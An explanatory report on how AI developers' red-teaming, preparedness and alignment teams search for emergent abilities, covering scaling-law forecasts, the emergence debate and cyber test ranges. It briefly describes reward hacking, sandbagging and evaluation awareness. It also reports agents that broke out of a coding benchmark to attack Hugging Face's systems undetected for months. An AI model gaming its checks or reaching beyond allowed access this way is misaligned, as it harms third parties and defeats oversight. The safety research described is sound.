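# How AI developers' research teams look for emergent behaviour in large models, and how they respond to what they find

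## What emergent behaviour is, and which teams look for it

In research on large AI models, emergent behaviour is any ability or tendency that a model's developers neither deliberately trained for nor expected. A new model may solve a kind of problem that no earlier model could solve, or it may pick up an unwanted habit, such as cheating on tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable models employ researchers to find such behaviour, ideally before they release the model. Few of their teams have "emergent behaviour" in the name. Red teaming, preparedness, alignment and interpretability teams do most of this work, and the companies divide it up differently.

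### From training to release

A large language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the network gets slightly better at predicting the next fragment. More training follows, much of it reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer's own staff and systems often start using the model before any public release, a stage called internal deployment.

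The last stage is release, if the developer goes ahead with it. The developer usually publishes a system card with the model, reporting on its tests, abilities and risks, but also decides which models need one. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), as the AI industry newsletter Obsolete noted at the time.

Nobody writes down what a large model will be able to do when it is finished. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a report on how AI companies study their own products, Alex Mallen of the safety research group Redwood Research contrasts this with ordinary software, whose programmers design specific behaviours. With a large model, Mallen says, "you're sort of growing it." Training raises or lowers a number, such as the score on a task or the error in predicting text, and the model can gain all sorts of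 skills as that number improves. Developers therefore find out what a model can do by giving it tasks and watching how it behaves.

RL can also produce unexpected behaviour, because the score only approximates what the developer wanted. For instance, a model that learns to tamper with the program that checks its answers will score well without solving the problem. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in training or testing without doing the task as intended. Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended, other than by honest mistake.

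### Emergent abilities and the wider sense of the term

An emergent ability is usually defined as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, following *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computation to train it, and earlier researchers had traced that curve over more than seven orders of magnitude. On some tasks, though, performance stays at the level of guessing across a long stretch of the same curve and then climbs. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted this climb from the smaller models' results.

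Three-digit addition is a simple example of emergent behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Greater scale was also enough to overcome a failure on Word in Context, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on word meaning. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters. Its builders reasonably suspected the network's design or training, and suggested a different kind of model as the remedy. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same broad design at 540 billion parameters.

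Techniques can be emergent too. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer helped only in models trained with roughly 10^23 arithmetic operations or more. The text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers is called its chain of thought, and it has since become one of the main things developers read to learn why a model did something.

Wei and colleagues took their broader idea of emergence, that a change in quantity brings about a change in the kind of behaviour, from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". *Emergence* (2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, credits their paper with making the idea precise for language models and says it has been cited more than 5,500 times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers still dispute whether the jumps are real or come from how tests score answers.

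In the 2022 paper, the researchers noted that the tasks they studied were not explicitly part of pretraining, and they thought it likely that nobody knew the full range of tasks the models could already perform. A model can therefore have an ability for some time before anyone thinks to test for it. The researchers also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. Better training data can bring it out in a smaller model, so parameter count is a poor safety limit.

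Successive models also now differ in more than size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, devotes a section to reasoning models, which gain abilities from reinforcement learning and from searching longer for an answer. For a developer in 2026, the useful comparison is often between a later model and an earlier one. On this reading, an emergent ability is one that is absent in smaller or earlier models, appears in a larger or later one, and could not be predicted by extrapolation.

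Emergent behaviour includes both what a model can do when it tries, which researchers call capability, and what it tends to do unprompted, which they call propensity. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows the difference. OpenAI had set its agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to solve a coding benchmark, and they attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. The attack showed a capability to break in and a propensity to do so when the task did not call for it. A test of hacking skill alone could have measured that capability without revealing the propensity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers were also among those who had disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests strayed outside their test environments.

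Capability and propensity need different tests, which go wrong in different ways. To measure a capability, researchers have to get the model to do its best, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. This is called elicitation. A test understates what the model can do if researchers do too little elicitation or if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. Underestimates matter because developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

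The search for propensities needs to be less structured. In an alignment audit, people or other models conduct an open-ended investigation of a model's tendencies before release or wider use. Evaluation awareness can make the results less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than it would elsewhere. Partly for that reason, developers also watch models in use with monitors, which are automated systems (usually other models) that review a model's actions, reasoning or internal activity and flag concerns.

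### Anthropic

According to Axios, every frontier developer now has a team dedicated to working out what its own AI is doing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed descriptions of its teams' roles. Its Frontier Red Team comes closest to looking specifically for emergent abilities. Red teaming is a security practice in which people attack their own side's system to find its weaknesses, and the team applies it to what a model knows and can do.

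Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) set out the method while the company was building the team. Specialists first work out what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to do harm, and how accurate it would have to be. They then spend a hundred hours or more learning how to get the most out of the model, and turn what they learn into automated tests that the company can rerun on the next model. In the first trial, biosecurity experts spent over 150 hours across six months with a version of Claude that lacked the public product's monitoring. The model rarely showed expert-level knowledge in most areas they studied but often did in others, and there were signs that this knowledge increased with model size. Anthropic concluded that serious risks might be two to three years away.

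By March 2025 the team had repeated the exercise over four model releases, and Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported early warning signs. In a year Claude had gone from high-school to undergraduate level in security contests, and from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. At that point, before the break-ins of 2026, the models still fell short of the levels at which Anthropic would have seen a substantially higher risk to national security. In the same post, Anthropic argued that the team's work helps it "move faster, not slower", because a company that has agreed its tests and thresholds beforehand can release models with more confidence.

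Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal reported in a profile of the Frontier Red Team that it had grown to 11 people, led by Logan Graham. Anthropic's recruiting notice *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* still describes the team as small, places it in the company's policy organisation and lists its 2026 focus as self-improving and highly autonomous systems. Anthropic has also grouped it with two other research teams, Societal Impacts and Economic Research, in the Anthropic Institute. The Institute is led by co-founder Jack Clark and reports publicly on what the company learns.

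Fortune (2025) described the team as the only one at an AI company with a mandate both to evaluate models and to publicise the findings widely, and said that its work improves the company's reputation for safety. Outsiders learn more this way than they otherwise would, but from a team whose employer benefits from appearing candid.

Some of the team's projects don't test for a particular danger. Its 2025 blog posts describe an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, another that measured how much Claude helped staff to operate a robot dog, and a series of hacking competitions for humans in which Claude often placed in the top quarter but behind the best teams. Such experiments can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. More recent work focuses more on defence. Anthropic's research pages describe a project in which the team used Claude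 to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries, and a service that scans such software for vulnerabilities.

Other teams at the company do the rest of the search. The Alignment team studies the risks that models pose and ways to keep them helpful, honest and harmless, so questions of propensity fall mainly to it. Evan Hubinger leads its stress-testing work, which examines whether Anthropic's own checks would catch a misaligned model. Around the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, Hubinger wrote that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard", as Axios reported. He added that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones that draw on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic also has an Interpretability team. The Societal Impacts team looks at how people use AI and how it affects them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for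 Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team that identifies misuse, responds to threats and builds defences.

Unexpected findings do not always fit this division. The 2026 cybersecurity tests measured capability, which the Frontier Red Team studies, but they revealed a tendency to break out of bounds, which is a matter for the Alignment team.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and others

Google DeepMind also tests its models for dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, and it has an interpretability group that shares its tools. In December 2025 the company released what Axios calls the largest open set of such tools so far. DeepMind likens them to a microscope and hopes to use them to find, among other things, "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". Such discrepancies would matter to anyone who relies on the chain of thought to explain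 a model's conduct. Google has at times been slow to publish its safety findings. Obsolete pointed out that in April 2025 the company had not yet issued a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people then considered the most capable model available.

Meta was among the companies that disclosed misbehaviour in cybersecurity tests in 2026, but less is publicly known about who at the company looks for such behaviour. The claim in Axios that every frontier developer has a team for understanding its own AI presumably covers Microsoft, xAI and the leading Chinese developers, but the article names no team at any of them and gives no mandates or sizes. The claim is therefore hard to check for these companies, and it would be a mistake to assume that they have an organisation like Anthropic's.

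### OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams so often that a list of them is out of date within months. In 2023 the company divided the work among three teams. Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Superalignment on keeping AI that is more intelligent than humans in line with human intentions, and Preparedness on assessing the newest models for serious risks, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). The split matched the distinction between propensity and capability fairly closely. In its statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI presented Superalignment, with a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured, as its response to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and Preparedness as its response to misuse of increasingly capable models.

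When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, it put Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, in charge and said the team would "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against" catastrophic risks. The announcement listed four areas: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the ability of a model to copy itself and adapt without human help. The team would also write and maintain the company's policy for deciding how to respond to these risks.

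Part of its work specifically addressed "unknown unknowns". OpenAI invited the public to propose plausible misuses that it might have missed, and offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best. It received hundreds of entries, and the winners included ways to set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country and to interfere with patients' medical doses. About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, a risk already on OpenAI's list.

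Most of the other teams did not last, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

| Team | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (2023) | Aligning AI that surpasses humans | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-like breadth of ability | OpenAI broke it up in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
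| Mission Alignment (2024) | Promoting the company's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams |
| Safety Systems (2023) | Safe deployment of models | It has reported to a head of research and safety since July 2026 |
| Preparedness (2023) | Assessing catastrophic risks | Its status came into dispute in August 2026 |

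Preparedness changed leaders several times. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune (2024) that people who worked mainly on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". By April 2025 Candela had left the post to become a self-described intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Obsolete that a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, now handled all safety governance, and that several teams shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic.

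A larger reorganisation followed in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure, and Mia Glaese, until then head of alignment, took over the safety teams as vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness at that point. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that several other senior people left in the same weeks, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

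### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. Other outlets quickly repeated the report, which came only weeks after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

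Engadget and The Next Web had both repeated the story. Engadget apologised and rewrote its headline. Its *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) says the site understands that the only change is that Scandinaro no longer heads the team. The Next Web conceded that it should have sought comment first, but left up its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). It added a note giving the denial and saying that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

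Despite the headlines, the two sides agree that separate leaders are now responsible for separate subjects. Scandinaro gave up the post after about five months but remains at OpenAI, where, The Next Web reports, he works on the implications of AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether the people who do this work are still a team. OpenAI's statement does not settle this, because the company named no new head of Preparedness and did not say whether the three leaders share a staff or a budget. The arrangement was not entirely new, since OpenAI had already talked about shared work in April 2025. "Disbanded" is probably too strong, but as far as anyone has reported, OpenAI no longer has anyone whose whole job is to weigh catastrophic risks across all subjects, because Jain is also responsible for the rest of safety systems.

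OpenAI's leaders defend the wider reorganisation as a way to bring safety work in sooner. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. His reason, given in a memo to staff that WIRED saw, was that the company now trains models much faster and has far less time between releases. A team that sees a model only at the end of that process has little time to find anything. Greg Brockman, the company's president, likewise promised "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. In support of the change, The Next Web argues that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, because the people who write the assessments are not the ones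 working closest to the models.

The main argument for a central team is independence. The Next Web cites critics of the July merger who say that a safety team inside the research organisation has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. A named team also gives regulators, reporters and the company's own staff someone to hold to account. A former employee had already told Obsolete in 2025 that it was hard, even from inside OpenAI, to tell what the company had promised on safety and who was working on it.

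Events in 2026 offer mixed evidence. The Next Web reports that the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack went undetected for months. OpenAI had a Preparedness team throughout that time, with either its own head or a vacancy for one, so having such a team did not guarantee early detection. In early August, after Scandinaro had stepped down, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical level. The company could therefore still act on a finding under the new arrangement, though it has not said who made the decision.

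Both of those cases concern cybersecurity, which has its own leader under either arrangement. The division by subject is more likely to matter for a finding that fits none of the subjects. In 2023, Preparedness had a strand of work for risks that nobody had listed, and persuasion was one of its four fields. OpenAI's August 2026 statement names leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement. Glaese's alignment researchers might well pick up an unexpected tendency, but the statement names no one below Jain to handle an unexpected ability outside those three fields.

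## Forecasts from smaller models and earlier training

Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers try to predict how it will perform before they train it. They train a series of much smaller models, measure how these improve with size, and extend the trend. This works well for a model's average error in predicting text, but far less well for particular abilities, which safety teams most need to foresee. Researchers have argued since 2022 about why abilities are harder to predict.

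### Scaling laws

Researchers call the average error the loss. For each token (a word or part of a word) in text that the model has not seen, they take the probability p that the model gave to the correct token and calculate −ln p. This comes to 0 if the model was certain and right, and to about 0.69 if it gave the correct token a probability of one half. A scaling law is a formula for how the average over a large body of text falls as a developer adds parameters, data and computation. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

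loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. One of these values, E, is the loss that would remain however far the developer scaled up. Computation grows with N times D, so a developer can also use the formula to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more data. Mistakes in this division are expensive. Under the first influential law, from 2020, parameters should grow much faster than data as the budget increases, and developers trained their early language models on too little data as a result. Under another law, from 2022, the two should grow at the same rate.

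Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out most of what a safety team wants to know, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Arithmetic makes up so little of that text that a model could learn to add three-digit numbers without any visible change in the loss curve.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described how overall performance followed a predictable trend as developers spent more on training, but specific abilities did not. The researchers believed that the predictability of overall performance was driving companies to develop large generative models rapidly.

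A few months later Wei and colleagues published their collection of emergent abilities. It included results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from history to law. Models trained with about 10^22 arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. The researchers already suspected that the scoring method partly explained such jumps. For six tasks they checked the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell even among small models whose scores stayed close to chance. But they pointed out that this did not help predict the size at which the scores would start to rise.

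In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a theory. Suppose that a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. If a task needs L tokens and the score counts only a perfect answer, the chance of success is roughly p^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The same calculation applies to any task with several steps. With ten steps it gives these figures:

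| Chance of success at each step | Average number of steps completed correctly | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Between the first row and the second, success at each step becomes 1.6 times as likely and success at the whole task about 110 times as likely. Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that completes the task 0.1% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it will usually seem to lack the ability. The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is not true, but their curves still looked much like the published ones.

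The researchers then re-examined the GPT-3 models, whose accuracy appeared to jump on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved steadily with model size. With a larger test, even the smallest model beat chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks where many of the jumps had been reported. Over 92% of those jumps appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave a point only if the model ranked the right option first. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which accounts for how much probability the model put on each option, the jumps disappeared.

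Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. They took small image-recognition networks that improved smoothly, gave credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row, and got the same kind of curve. They claimed that scoring had produced some of the reported cases, but they did not rule out that large models have emergent abilities.

### What the scoring explanation leaves open

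The p^L calculation explains how steady progress can look sudden, and why giving partial credit and using bigger tests can help. But it can't predict how large a model must be to get each step right 80% of the time. A developer would still have to forecast p, the chance of getting each step right, for the specific task, and a scaling law for general text does not provide that.

The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters, since someone who completes nine of the ten steps of a break-in has not broken in. Colin Raffel, one of Wei's co-authors, made a similar point in the Communications of the ACM article *What Would the Chatbot Say?* He accepted that smaller models may be on the right track before they get an answer right, but said that larger ones are still "suddenly able to perform a task under the natural definition of performing the task".

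Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also objects that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, in which case the smoothness is partly hindsight. For some tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, there is no obvious smooth measure to use instead. The plan includes this objection even though it relies on the assumption that AI capabilities will improve roughly continuously, which Schaeffer's result would support. It adds that better prompting, tools or later training might produce larger jumps than the benchmark averages show. But a company chooses when to introduce those improvements, so it can test again when it does.

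Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, during training. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, whether the researchers used accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. The Brier score had removed the jumps from LaMDA's results, but the models and tasks were different, so both findings can be right.

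Three years later, the debate has mostly settled between the two positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not others. Researchers have found sharp transitions in smooth measures, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during a single training run. But they still cannot say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works.

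### Predicting an ability by fine-tuning

A developer whose current models all score at chance on a task has no trend to extrapolate. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get one by fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further, on examples of that single task. Fine-tuning brought out the ability in models otherwise too weak to show it, and with more examples it worked on even weaker models.

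The experiment used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved partway through training. The models were tested on MMLU, mathematics word problems, common-sense questions and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical. With only a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter models did no better than chance, or barely better, while the larger models eventually passed it. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest models on varying amounts of data and recorded the pretraining loss at which the ability appeared for each amount. They fitted a curve to these points and extended it back to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. On all four benchmarks, the loss predicted by the curve was within 0.1 of the loss at which the larger models passed chance.

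The researchers then tested how early they could have made the forecast. It worked on MMLU using models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 times less for the mathematics problems, but only 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. They also applied the method to a hard programming benchmark on which all of Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero, even the largest, with 70 billion parameters. It predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this prediction, because Meta had not trained a Llama 2 model of that size.

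This method is real progress on a problem with no earlier solution, but it gives little advance warning. By comparison, OpenAI has made forecasts across a thousandfold gap in computation for tasks on which small models already do better than chance. Snell and colleagues caution that the forecast may fail if the next model has a different design or learns in a different way, as many recent models do. Fine-tuning may also be less informative about agents, whose work combines many skills. Because someone has to choose the task and collect examples of it first, the method could help with dangers that a developer has already listed, but it cannot find an ability that nobody has thought of.

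### Why the random starting point matters

A developer fills the network with random numbers before training, and the order of the training data is usually random too. Both depend on a number called the seed. Scaling studies generally train one model of each size and treat the result as typical of that size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

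Researchers trained small networks on addition, with 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successes grew gradually with size, so a researcher who trained only one network per size might see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds. Some networks first acquired the ability at three layers, well below the size at which most did. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure of error, so the split was not caused by all-or-nothing scoring.

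Repeating this with full-sized language models would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took two small Qwen2.5 models, reset the last layer at random 80 times, and trained each version on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter versions split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form, and the other did at least as well as random guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions all scored around the level of random guessing or above it. The experiment shows that chance can decide whether a language model appears to have an ability, but it is only modest evidence about large models because much of the split came from the answer format rather than knowledge.

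Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same randomness in ordinary language models and looked for its cause. They used Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training and ten seeds for each size they studied. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, all ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models learned the task at different times depending on the seed, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

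The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token counts when the model predicts the next one. Parts of the network called attention heads went from spreading their weight almost evenly to concentrating it on the few tokens that mattered. To test whether this caused the leap, the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the leap into the model just before it. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could. In separate experiments with artificial data, such patterns became harder to learn as the text got longer. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right pattern, the long period without progress disappeared.

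These results help explain how a model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, its average loss across them can still fall smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues see their findings as support for that idea, which other researchers had proposed earlier. But their language models had fewer than half a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary, so whether the same holds for complex abilities in large models remains an open question. The attention patterns help explain a jump in ability, but they are of limited use for forecasting it because they form at about the same time.

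Because of this randomness, a small trial model can lack an ability through bad luck, and a second run of the same recipe might turn out differently. In both studies, larger models acquired a given skill more reliably. The uncertainty is probably greatest for skills that a model is only just able to learn, which are also the skills developers are trying to predict when they forecast new abilities.

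### How far small experiments can go

In October 2026, Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University examined whether small experiments had been as useful as scaling laws had led researchers to expect. Other researchers had found scaling laws unreliable when they were based on models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. The new study attributes much of this unreliability to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how much each step changes the network.

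The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 they could see an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models need this many trials because few combinations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

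Even with careful tuning, small errors grow as researchers extend the curve. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend small experiments mainly for questions such as which of two network designs will work better at scale, and are more cautious about exact forecasts. Their results concern loss. Performance on individual tasks is even harder to predict, and an earlier study led by Lourie found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

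The same paper relies on the observation that models pretrained on the same data and with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when they differ in size and design. Developers can therefore use loss as a rough measure of a model's progress, but it doesn't predict what will appear at a loss that no model has reached.

### Watching for a break in the trend

Developers can track whether overall progress is speeding up, even though individual abilities are hard to forecast. The research group Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in four measures of capability. The group fitted several curves to past results and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence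 of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

Anthropic has its own index and publishes estimates of how much faster it is rising than before. Todd could not get a clear account of how it differs from Epoch's, but guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's includes more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the movement at the top of Epoch's. If so, Anthropic's index would be the better early sign of AI speeding up AI research, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

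In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the pattern depends on which models are included. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading fails when the company's unreleased models are included, so people outside the company can miss an acceleration that its staff can see.

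OpenAI takes its main measurement of a model after pretraining, before any later training. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought. Models below 0.8 showed what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at around 0.76 they began to solve one long-standing mathematical problem after another.

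If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models give to the correct next token rose only from about 37% to 47% as the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR used the same figures to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. METR found a larger role for automation at Anthropic, but it used a different measure.

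Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, and notes that the company admits the test sample is small, but Mowshowitz thinks the measurement explanation is unlikely. The more serious problem is that pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens to a model after pretraining. This loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

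METR's time horizon measures how long a programming task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a human. It rose over the same period from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, though the second number is only implied by the figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Anyone who watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, so a steady loss curve is no reason for a developer to relax its testing.

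Task-based measures also have weaknesses. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. The jump could therefore be mostly noise. An index that combines benchmarks also hides differences between abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the general scores researchers extract from collections of benchmarks are often little more than a proxy for model size.

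Faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

A break in trend is therefore mainly a warning about timing. If capabilities advance twice as fast, they change twice as much between a developer's quarterly tests, and thresholds that seemed a year away may be six months away. The developer cannot tell from the curve which ability will come next, or what a model will tend to do with it. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear as OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki also says OpenAI does not know what those abilities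 will be and may not be testing for them.

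## Tests for capabilities named in advance

A developer that cannot forecast its next model's abilities can still test the finished model for the ones it fears most. It names an ability, such as breaking into a company's network without help, and builds tasks that approximate it. Testers give the model tools and several attempts, compare the results with those of people or earlier models, and judge whether they can rule out that the model has reached a capability threshold. Such testing is best documented publicly in cybersecurity, where testers can watch a whole attack on a simulated network without harming anyone.

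### How a hacking test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading companies' models, first tested models with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles from hacking competitions in which a player attacks a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for the risks AISI wanted to study, and rarely included anyone monitoring for intruders. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, simulated networks of many machines.

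AISI now tests models' cyber capabilities with both puzzles and ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 puzzles, each testing a narrow skill, at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest require at least ten years' experience in the field. The ranges test whether a model can plan and sustain a long attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step route to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

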